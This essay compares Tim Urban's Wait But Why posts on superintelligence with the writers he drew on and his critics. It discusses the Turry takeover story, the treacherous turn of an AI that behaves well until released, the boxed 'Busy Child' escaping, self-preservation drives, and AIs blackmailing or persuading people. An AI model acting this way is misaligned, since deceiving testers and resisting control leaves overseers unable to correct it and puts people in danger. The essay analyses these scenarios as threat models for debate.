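| It has DNA delivered to laboratories to make nanobots | The "mail-ordered DNA" scenario, which Bostrom credits to Yudkowsky |
| Nanobots on every square metre of the Earth release gas | A "strike", in which tiny factories produce nerve gas from "every square meter of the globe" |
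| Probes colonise other planets | Self-copying probes that spread through space |

The gas also comes from Bostrom, who offers it as one possibility alongside mosquito-like robots. He says a superintelligence could probably think of something more effective, and he warns readers not to fixate on such details, which he means only as illustrations. Urban added the company, the handwriting, the cheerful note and the hour online.

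Urban credits Bostrom for the list of "superpowers" that Turry gains, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and technology research. Bostrom defines a superpower more strictly, as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Urban treats superpowers as talents that arrive when general intelligence rises, which makes it easy to miss how much the story assumes. The least likely part may be the beginning, where new code turns a handwriting machine into a superintelligence while its makers notice only that it is doing well.

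The story explains well how a harmless goal could lead to a massacre without any malice, but it can't show that this is likely. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable as a forecast, because more things have to happen as described.

Turry's good behaviour illustrates what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Developers might test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. But a machine with a bad goal would also behave well if it understood that this would get it released, so passing the test would be little evidence that its goal was good.

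After the story, Urban tries to find a better goal for an AI, again drawing largely on Bostrom. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into smiles, and one told to make them happy might put electrodes in their brains. Urban adds cases of his own, such as an AI that ends hunger by killing everyone. Bostrom anticipates the objection that a superintelligent machine would know what we meant. He agrees that it might, but says it would still pursue the goal its programmers wrote down and use its knowledge of their wishes only to avoid being stopped.

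### Barrat and the older sources

Barrat opens *Our Final Invention* with a scene much like Turry's. An AI called the "Busy Child" runs on a supercomputer, rewrites its own program and soon passes human intelligence. Its makers have cut it off from the internet as a precaution, and Barrat considers how it might persuade them to let it out. Urban's engineers, unlike the Busy Child's makers, don't know what they have built, which makes Turry's escape easier to believe. Urban's three notes citing Barrat are for other passages, so the resemblance may come as much from shared sources as from borrowing.

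One shared source is I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Barrat took his title from this phrase. Near the end of Part 2, Urban repeats the phrase without Good's condition, though much of the post is about whether anyone could meet it.

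Another is the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that most goal-seeking systems would try to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. Barrat uses these drives to explain the Busy Child. In a review article, Goertzel (2015) says Bostrom's case for instrumental goals is essentially Omohundro's. In Part 2, Omohundro's name appears only on the reading list, in the title of someone else's paper.

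Yudkowsky contributed more than Urban's two notes citing him suggest. Urban credits Bostrom with the scale that puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, but Bostrom quotes it from Yudkowsky. The scale illustrates how an AI could seem merely stupid for years and then pass the whole human range in a month or so. The DNA deliveries probably also came from Yudkowsky through Bostrom. Urban took "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for a safe goal, directly from him, though Urban was "definitely not" excited to stake humanity's fate on a computer's reading of it.

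Goertzel thinks Yudkowsky had already put forward every big idea in Bostrom's book, though less systematically. The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* similarly credits Bostrom with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academia. The agreement between Urban's sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bostrom and Barrat both drew on Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

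### Muehlhauser's corrections

Muehlhauser accepted the main argument but thought Urban had misdescribed the AI of 2015. Urban wrote that AI systems have goals, such as a GPS's goal of giving efficient directions. Muehlhauser replied that most systems had no overall goal. As far as he could tell, Apple's Siri mainly followed a long list of rules for answering requests. He expected this to change as machines became more independent, because nobody can write a rule for every situation. A military drone already received a destination and worked out its own route. Muehlhauser's correction makes Turry a poor guide to the AI of 2015 but doesn't undermine the argument about future machines.

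Urban also claimed that many groups were trying to build AI that could improve itself. That was true only in the sense that ordinary machine learning systems get better at a task through practice. According to Muehlhauser, almost nobody was working directly on the repeated self-redesign that an intelligence explosion requires, because it was too far beyond what anyone could do. He also doubted that a serious project could stay hidden, since tracking about 500 researchers would probably cover the best 150 in the world, and colleagues would notice if a leading one vanished. Urban's scenario of a sudden takeoff in an unknown office was therefore harder to defend in 2015 than he suggested.

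Some of the corrections make the danger look worse. Urban first says that Turry began as a Friendly AI and "turned Unfriendly", though he later takes this back. Muehlhauser explained that, as people in the field used the terms, an AI that seems to turn unfriendly was unfriendly all along but too weak to do harm. People therefore make the mistake when they design the machine, and years of good behaviour don't show that they avoided it.

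For the same reason, Muehlhauser doubted that developers could add safety at the end. He imagined a security expert who has three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. The expert can't do it, because Windows was designed to be cheap, flexible and easy to use, and he would have to start again from a system built for security. Urban had worried that developers would put off choosing a safe goal, but Muehlhauser argued that most early designs might not be safe with any goal. In 2017 he added a note saying that researchers disagree a great deal about this.

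### Goertzel and Cegłowski

Goertzel's objections carry some weight because he agrees with so much of the rest of the argument. He develops AI himself, expects human-level machines fairly soon and thinks superintelligence would follow within years. He objects to treating a danger as likely because it is possible. He writes that physics allows a person's head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken, yet nobody worries about it. Most conceivable minds may be indifferent to humans, but developers build and teach an AI rather than picking a mind at random, and what it learns from them will shape its goals.

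Goertzel also thinks the electrodes and frozen smiles are a problem only for designs that pursue an explicit, hand-written goal. An AI that absorbed human values from long contact with people might avoid that problem, although he concedes that it could learn the wrong lessons. He suggests looking for the treacherous turn in experiments with weaker systems.

Bostrom can partly answer this, because he never assumed that developers choose goals at random. He argued that simple goals are the easiest to write and that a bad outcome is the default only without a special effort. But this answer is weaker if developers don't write goals at all. Goertzel also complains that Bostrom hedges every sentence while suggesting that doom is probable. The part about doom applies more to Urban, who drops the hedges and concludes that "almost any AI will default to Unfriendly AI" unless its makers take care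 to prevent it.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the argument in a 2016 talk. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* restates and answers his points one by one. One of those points is that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a brilliant machine obsessed with paperclips makes little sense. MIRI answers that a large company can have an elaborate organisation and still aim simply to maximise its value. This example shows that a complex system can have a simple goal, but not that AI will have one.

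Cegłowski also suggested that a superintelligent machine might be as unambitious as a brilliant roommate of his, who spent his days playing World of Warcraft. MIRI agreed that people don't maximise anything and that an AI with limited ambitions would be safer. But it replied that laziness is harder to specify than maximisation and that companies earn more from systems that do more, so someone would have to design the limits on purpose.

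He also argues that Einstein's intellect would not have helped him much in getting a cat into a carrier. MIRI responded that people are easier to influence than cats. A program with an internet connection can hire, persuade or blackmail them without a body. That answers the objection that a machine in a box is helpless, but it leaves open how much the machine could achieve through persuasion.

MIRI conceded Cegłowski's point that people who can't build a secure webcam won't solve ethics in a single attempt. It said that a sensible plan would avoid having to get everything right the first time, for example by giving early systems limited tasks. Urban tells readers that humanity will have "one and only one shot", but his own sources were working on ways to avoid depending on a single attempt.

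### Motives that nobody programmed

Urban writes on Wait But Why that an AI system's motivation is whatever we programmed it to be. Today's leading models instead learn their dispositions in training. Their developers write a procedure that adjusts a neural network, first on huge amounts of text and then on examples and feedback, until it behaves more or less as they want. Nobody can simply look up the resulting dispositions in the code. Turry also learns, from good and bad ratings, yet Urban assumes that it ends up with exactly the goal its engineers wrote in English.

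This is evidence against the story's picture of a machine that follows one written sentence to the letter. It is less reassuring about control, because a machine can end up with motives its developers never chose, and it may still behave well in training.

Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only as the sponsor intended, by answering questions helpfully, being pleasant company and earning money. Once it can put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, it prefers that method because it is more reliable. Until then, it behaves like a machine that shares the sponsor's wishes. Training based on feedback about behavior would reward both machines equally, so the problem doesn't depend on anyone having written the goal by hand. Finding out which of the two machines training tends to produce would take experiments of the kind Goertzel proposed,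 since neither Bostrom's argument nor Urban's story can establish it.

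## How Urban joined Kurzweil's promise to Bostrom's warning

Kurzweil expects superintelligence to make people immortal, and Bostrom fears that it will wipe them out. Urban combines these outcomes in one image, as the two ways to fall off a balance beam.

### The balance beam

On Wait But Why, Urban compares every species to a walker on a balance beam who eventually falls off. He writes that 99.9% of species have so far fallen into extinction, which he says Bostrom calls an attractor state, meaning one that species tend to fall into and never leave. According to Urban, Bostrom sees a second attractor on the other side of the beam, species immortality, which nothing on Earth has yet been intelligent enough to reach. Urban writes that ASI would make it reachable for the first time, and would have such a large effect that humanity would probably fall to one side or the other.

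Urban gives no source for the attractor states, but the idea fits what Bostrom says elsewhere. The New Yorker quotes him as saying that humanity's very long-term future "may be relatively easy to predict", which makes sense if it can end up in only a few states.

Extinction is clearly an attractor, but immortality is one only if superintelligence keeps reducing the risk of extinction. If a species runs a 1% risk of extinction every century, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 37%, and its chance of lasting 100,000 years is about 0.004%. No species can survive forever at a constant risk, however small. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the total risk stays below 2%, so the species has about a 98% chance of never dying out.

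Urban's picture also leaves out some of the outcomes that worry Bostrom. If humans lived forever under a machine that kept them miserable, that would be an existential disaster by Bostrom's (2009) definition, yet it would fall on the good side of Urban's beam. Urban cites the Müller–Bostrom poll as evidence that there is little middle ground, since its respondents gave a neutral outcome only 17% on average. But the poll also offered merely good and merely bad outcomes, neither of which means immortality or extinction.

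Urban also treats two kinds of immortality as one. A species can last forever even if each of its members dies at 80. Bostrom's warning is mainly about the species, while Kurzweil promises endless life to individuals, including some who are alive now. The difference matters at the end of Part 2, when Urban asks how long humanity should wait.

### The map of experts

Urban charts the experts by when they expect ASI and how good or bad they think it will be. Most of the opinions he read fell into the "Main Camp", and over three quarters of the experts fell into two smaller camps inside it. "Confident Corner" is for people who are sure ASI will turn out well, such as Kurzweil, Goertzel and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. "Anxious Avenue", where Urban puts Yudkowsky, is near the middle because the people in it find both extremes plausible.

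These proportions are Urban's own impression. He didn't count a sample of experts, and people who write about superintelligence are more likely than other scientists to think it matters.

Muehlhauser, who knew many of the people on Anxious Avenue, wrote that they were often gloomier than the chart suggests. Many were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Others were more hopeful, including a researcher who put the chance of a really good outcome at about 65% but thought it well worth paying hundreds of scientists to work on the remaining risk. Someone 75% confident of extinction belongs well towards the bad end of the chart, so by putting such people near the middle, Urban makes the two camps look closer than they were.

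### Kurzweil's route to immortality

Kurzweil expects revolutions in biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI to bring about the singularity by 2045. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and its most ambitious form would place individual atoms. The physicist Richard Feynman argued in 1959 that nothing in physics rules this out. If it worked, the cost of an object would depend on how complicated its structure was rather than how rare its materials were. Urban reports that Kurzweil expected the technology by the 2020s. Muehlhauser suspected that "approximately zero nanotechnologists" would agree.

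In Kurzweil's account, tiny robots in the bloodstream would first repair or replace worn-out cells, which could reverse ageing. Machines would then replace whole organs. Self-propelled artificial blood cells would make the heart unnecessary. Additions to the brain would connect it to the cloud and let people think billions of times faster. Eventually people would be entirely artificial, with no biological body to fall ill or wear out.

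Urban argues that this is possible because ageing is only physical wear. A car would run forever if someone replaced each part as it wore down, and he sees the body as a more complex version of the car. The comparison shows why ageing might not be inevitable, but it gives little idea of how hard it would be to stop. A mechanic has the car's plans and can turn off the engine, whereas a brain has to keep working, and nobody knows how to replace its parts without losing memories. Urban assumes that ASI would find a way. In a note, he mentions the debate over whether a wholly artificial person would still be the same person. If not, Kurzweil's last step would produce a copy and the original would die.

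The same technology appears in the frightening half of the post. Urban explains the old "grey goo" scenario, in which robots that copy themselves use living things as raw material. Life on Earth contains about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and a robot might need 10⁶, so 10³⁹ robots would use up all of them. One robot would reach that number after about 130 doublings, or three and a half hours at 100 seconds each. Drexler, the engineer who coined "grey goo", emailed Urban to say that the scenario "belongs with the zombies". But nanobots do the killing in the Turry story, so both of Urban's endings depend on a technology that may never work as described.

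### How good a forecaster is Kurzweil?

Urban knows these predictions sound mad, and he introduces them with Kurzweil's biography, which he calls important. He lists Kurzweil's inventions, five bestselling books and praise from Bill Gates. He says Kurzweil has "a pretty good record" of correct predictions, and links to an article that puts their accuracy at 86%.

Muehlhauser pointed out that the figure comes from a self-assessment that Kurzweil published in 2010. It matches Kurzweil's claim to have been right on 127 of 147 predictions. Kurzweil rated his predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) even higher. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he judged 89 of the book's 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially so.

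Independent graders were much less generous. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. His nine direct volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp, at Forbes, also found most of the predictions wrong. One of them was that falling computer prices would have led to continued economic expansion by 2009, but the economy was in deep recession that year.

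It is hard to say whether 42% is a good score. Kurzweil predicted that drivers would use "intelligent roads" for long journeys, and also that most local roads would still be conventional. A grader marked the first forecast false and the second true, although hardly anyone in 1999 would have disputed the second. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were so specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at judging himself. Muehlhauser guessed that the record was "actually pretty impressive", and noted that nobody else had written down so many technological forecasts over several decades. But the predictions for 2019 did worse, and volunteers rated about half of them plainly false.

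A commenter on Armstrong's post who had graded some of the predictions wrote that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology, where he expected too much change. If that is right, Kurzweil's record supports his dates for AI more than his promise of immortality, which depends on biology and very small machines.

### Why the two halves fit

Urban expected Kurzweil's critics to call his vision impossible, but he found people saying that it could all happen if humanity reached ASI safely, which they considered the hard part. As an example, he quotes a long passage in which Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could eliminate disease and poverty and give people an "indefinite lifespan" by stopping ageing or letting them upload their minds to computers. Bostrom therefore shares much of Kurzweil's view of what superintelligence could do, but disagrees with him about whether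 people could control it.

The promise is also part of why Bostrom warns about superintelligence. He told Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that his main motivation is a "huge prize that is ours to lose". He thinks a future that good justifies great care to avoid missing it. Urban is therefore fair to Bostrom in joining his warning to Kurzweil's promise, since Bostrom never thought superintelligence was only a threat.

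Muehlhauser objected that Bostrom and Kurzweil are both famous futurists, so their agreement shows little about scientific opinion. He shared their view of what a well-controlled superintelligence could achieve, but thought that most AI scientists, and most people with doctorates, would probably say, "Obviously that stuff can't happen." Urban had looked for critics among people who already took superintelligence seriously, so the agreement he found was within that group.

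### Two kinds of acceleration

The first real conflict is over why progress should speed up. In Part 1, Urban calls the intelligence explosion the "ultimate example" of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Yudkowsky (2007) had already complained about people who mix these ideas together. He separated three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. Urban uses all three of the strong claims:

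| School | Core claim | Strong claim | In Urban's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date new inventions | $1,000 will buy a brain's worth of computing by 2025 |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange | Nobody can predict what happens after that | "There is no way to know what ASI will do" |
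| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement leads to more than one other, so intelligence shoots up | A machine goes from a four-year-old's level to ASI within hours |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another while the strong ones tend to conflict. If smarter machines speed up research enormously, progress won't follow a smooth curve, and dates predicted from that curve will be wrong. If nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, then nobody can predict the benefits Kurzweil promises or the disaster in Urban's Turry story. Kurzweil's dates show the conflict, since they leave 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity, while in Urban's most dramatic scenario a machine goes from human-level intelligence to superintelligence in an afternoon.

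Bostrom also avoids relying on growth curves like Kurzweil's. He writes in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* that it is "not a book about 'technological acceleration'", and that his case "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". He does describe one such exercise, by the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would have the economy doubling about every two weeks. Bostrom finds this suggestive but puts little weight on it. He told Fitch that he also tends to avoid the word "exponential", because people use it to mean "fast" when it refers to a specific pattern of growth.

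If computing stopped getting cheaper tomorrow, Kurzweil's predicted dates would be wrong, but a machine might still be able to redesign itself. Decades of falling prices also don't show that an intelligence explosion will happen. Urban's readers could easily make the mistake of rejecting Bostrom's argument because they distrust Kurzweil's graphs, or accepting it because they like them.

Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the explosion into three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop would probably start first and run fastest, since it only requires training new models, while the production loop requires building new factories. A software explosion would look more like Bostrom's picture of one project racing ahead. An explosion that needed all three loops would involve much more of the economy,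 as Kurzweil's law does.

### "Because it will be us"

The second conflict is about control. Urban quotes Kurzweil's answer to the danger, which is that superintelligence will come out of many separate efforts and become part of our infrastructure, bodies and brains. Kurzweil says it will reflect our values "because it will be us".

The orthogonality thesis directly challenges this. Bostrom concludes from it that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share our values. Kurzweil could reply that the superintelligence he describes would grow out of human minds, but his timetable makes that reply hard to defend. According to the jacket of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he forecasts that AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s and that people will be able to connect their brains directly to it by 2045. A superintelligence would therefore exist for several years before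 people could merge with it, and its goals would matter from the start.

Merging with AI might not settle the matter. Kurzweil expects the connection to increase human intelligence a millionfold, so nearly all of a person's thinking would take place in the artificial part. Whether that person kept human values would depend on how that part was designed. A design that preserved people's values would preserve those of cruel people as well as kind ones.

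Urban complains that Kurzweil spends only about 20 of the more than 700 pages of *The Singularity Is Near* on the dangers. That count is rough because it depends on which passages one includes, and the book has a whole chapter on the promise and peril of new technologies. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a much shorter book, the chapter called "Peril" takes up 20 pages. But whether Kurzweil has an answer for the years before the merger matters more than the number of pages.

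### Is it worth waiting?

Urban ends Part 2 by arguing with himself. When he thinks of everyone who might live in the next million years, he wants humanity to take as long as it needs to make AI safe. But he also thinks about not dying. He writes that it would be "a massive bummer" if someone cured death just after he died, and that future people aren't hoping for anything, because they don't exist.

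Urban jokes about this, but philosophers disagree about the same thing. Some take an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, while others take a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom has worked out what each view implies about delay.

Bostrom took the impersonal view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of flourishing. Even a very long delay is therefore worthwhile if it makes the transition slightly safer. On this view, Urban's cautious side is right.

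Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view and arrives at nearly the opposite advice. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing the operation is also fatal. Without superintelligence, the average person alive has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when:

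(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

That number comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching at all. If people can wait while safety improves, the threshold is much lower. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly and pointless if it improves very slowly. In many cases he recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

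The result depends heavily on Kurzweil's promise of much longer lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the 97% would fall to 33%. People would also lose less by waiting if ordinary medicine made them live much longer. Preferences would differ by age, since an 80-year-old has far less time to wait than a child.

Bostrom doesn't present this as his final view. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on its discussion page, he says he had planned to analyse the impersonal side too, but set it aside and might never do it. Replying to readers, he wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". This caution is easy to lose, as it was when Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

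*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that people who mainly value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Developers who hope to escape death themselves therefore have a reason to launch AGI earlier than would be best for everyone else.

### Where the authors went next

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps his predicted dates and still expects humans to merge with AI. Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is another warning about AI.

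Bostrom has turned more of his attention to the good outcome. He told Fitch that one aim of *Superintelligence* had been to get people to take the danger seriously, and that this had largely succeeded. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asks what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems. *Nick Bostrom*, an encyclopedia article, summarises his worry that machines would make work and many leisure activities pointless, so people could be extremely well off and still struggle to find meaning. Urban hardly considers this, and in Part 2 he treats landing on the right side of the beam as the end of the problem.

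Urban has since endorsed a much stronger warning, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. He said it might prove to be the most important book of our time. His endorsement doesn't commit him to the ban, but it puts him closer to the cautious side of his own argument than he was in 2015. Bostrom countered that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" in his 2026 paper, which he wrote partly as a reply to the book.
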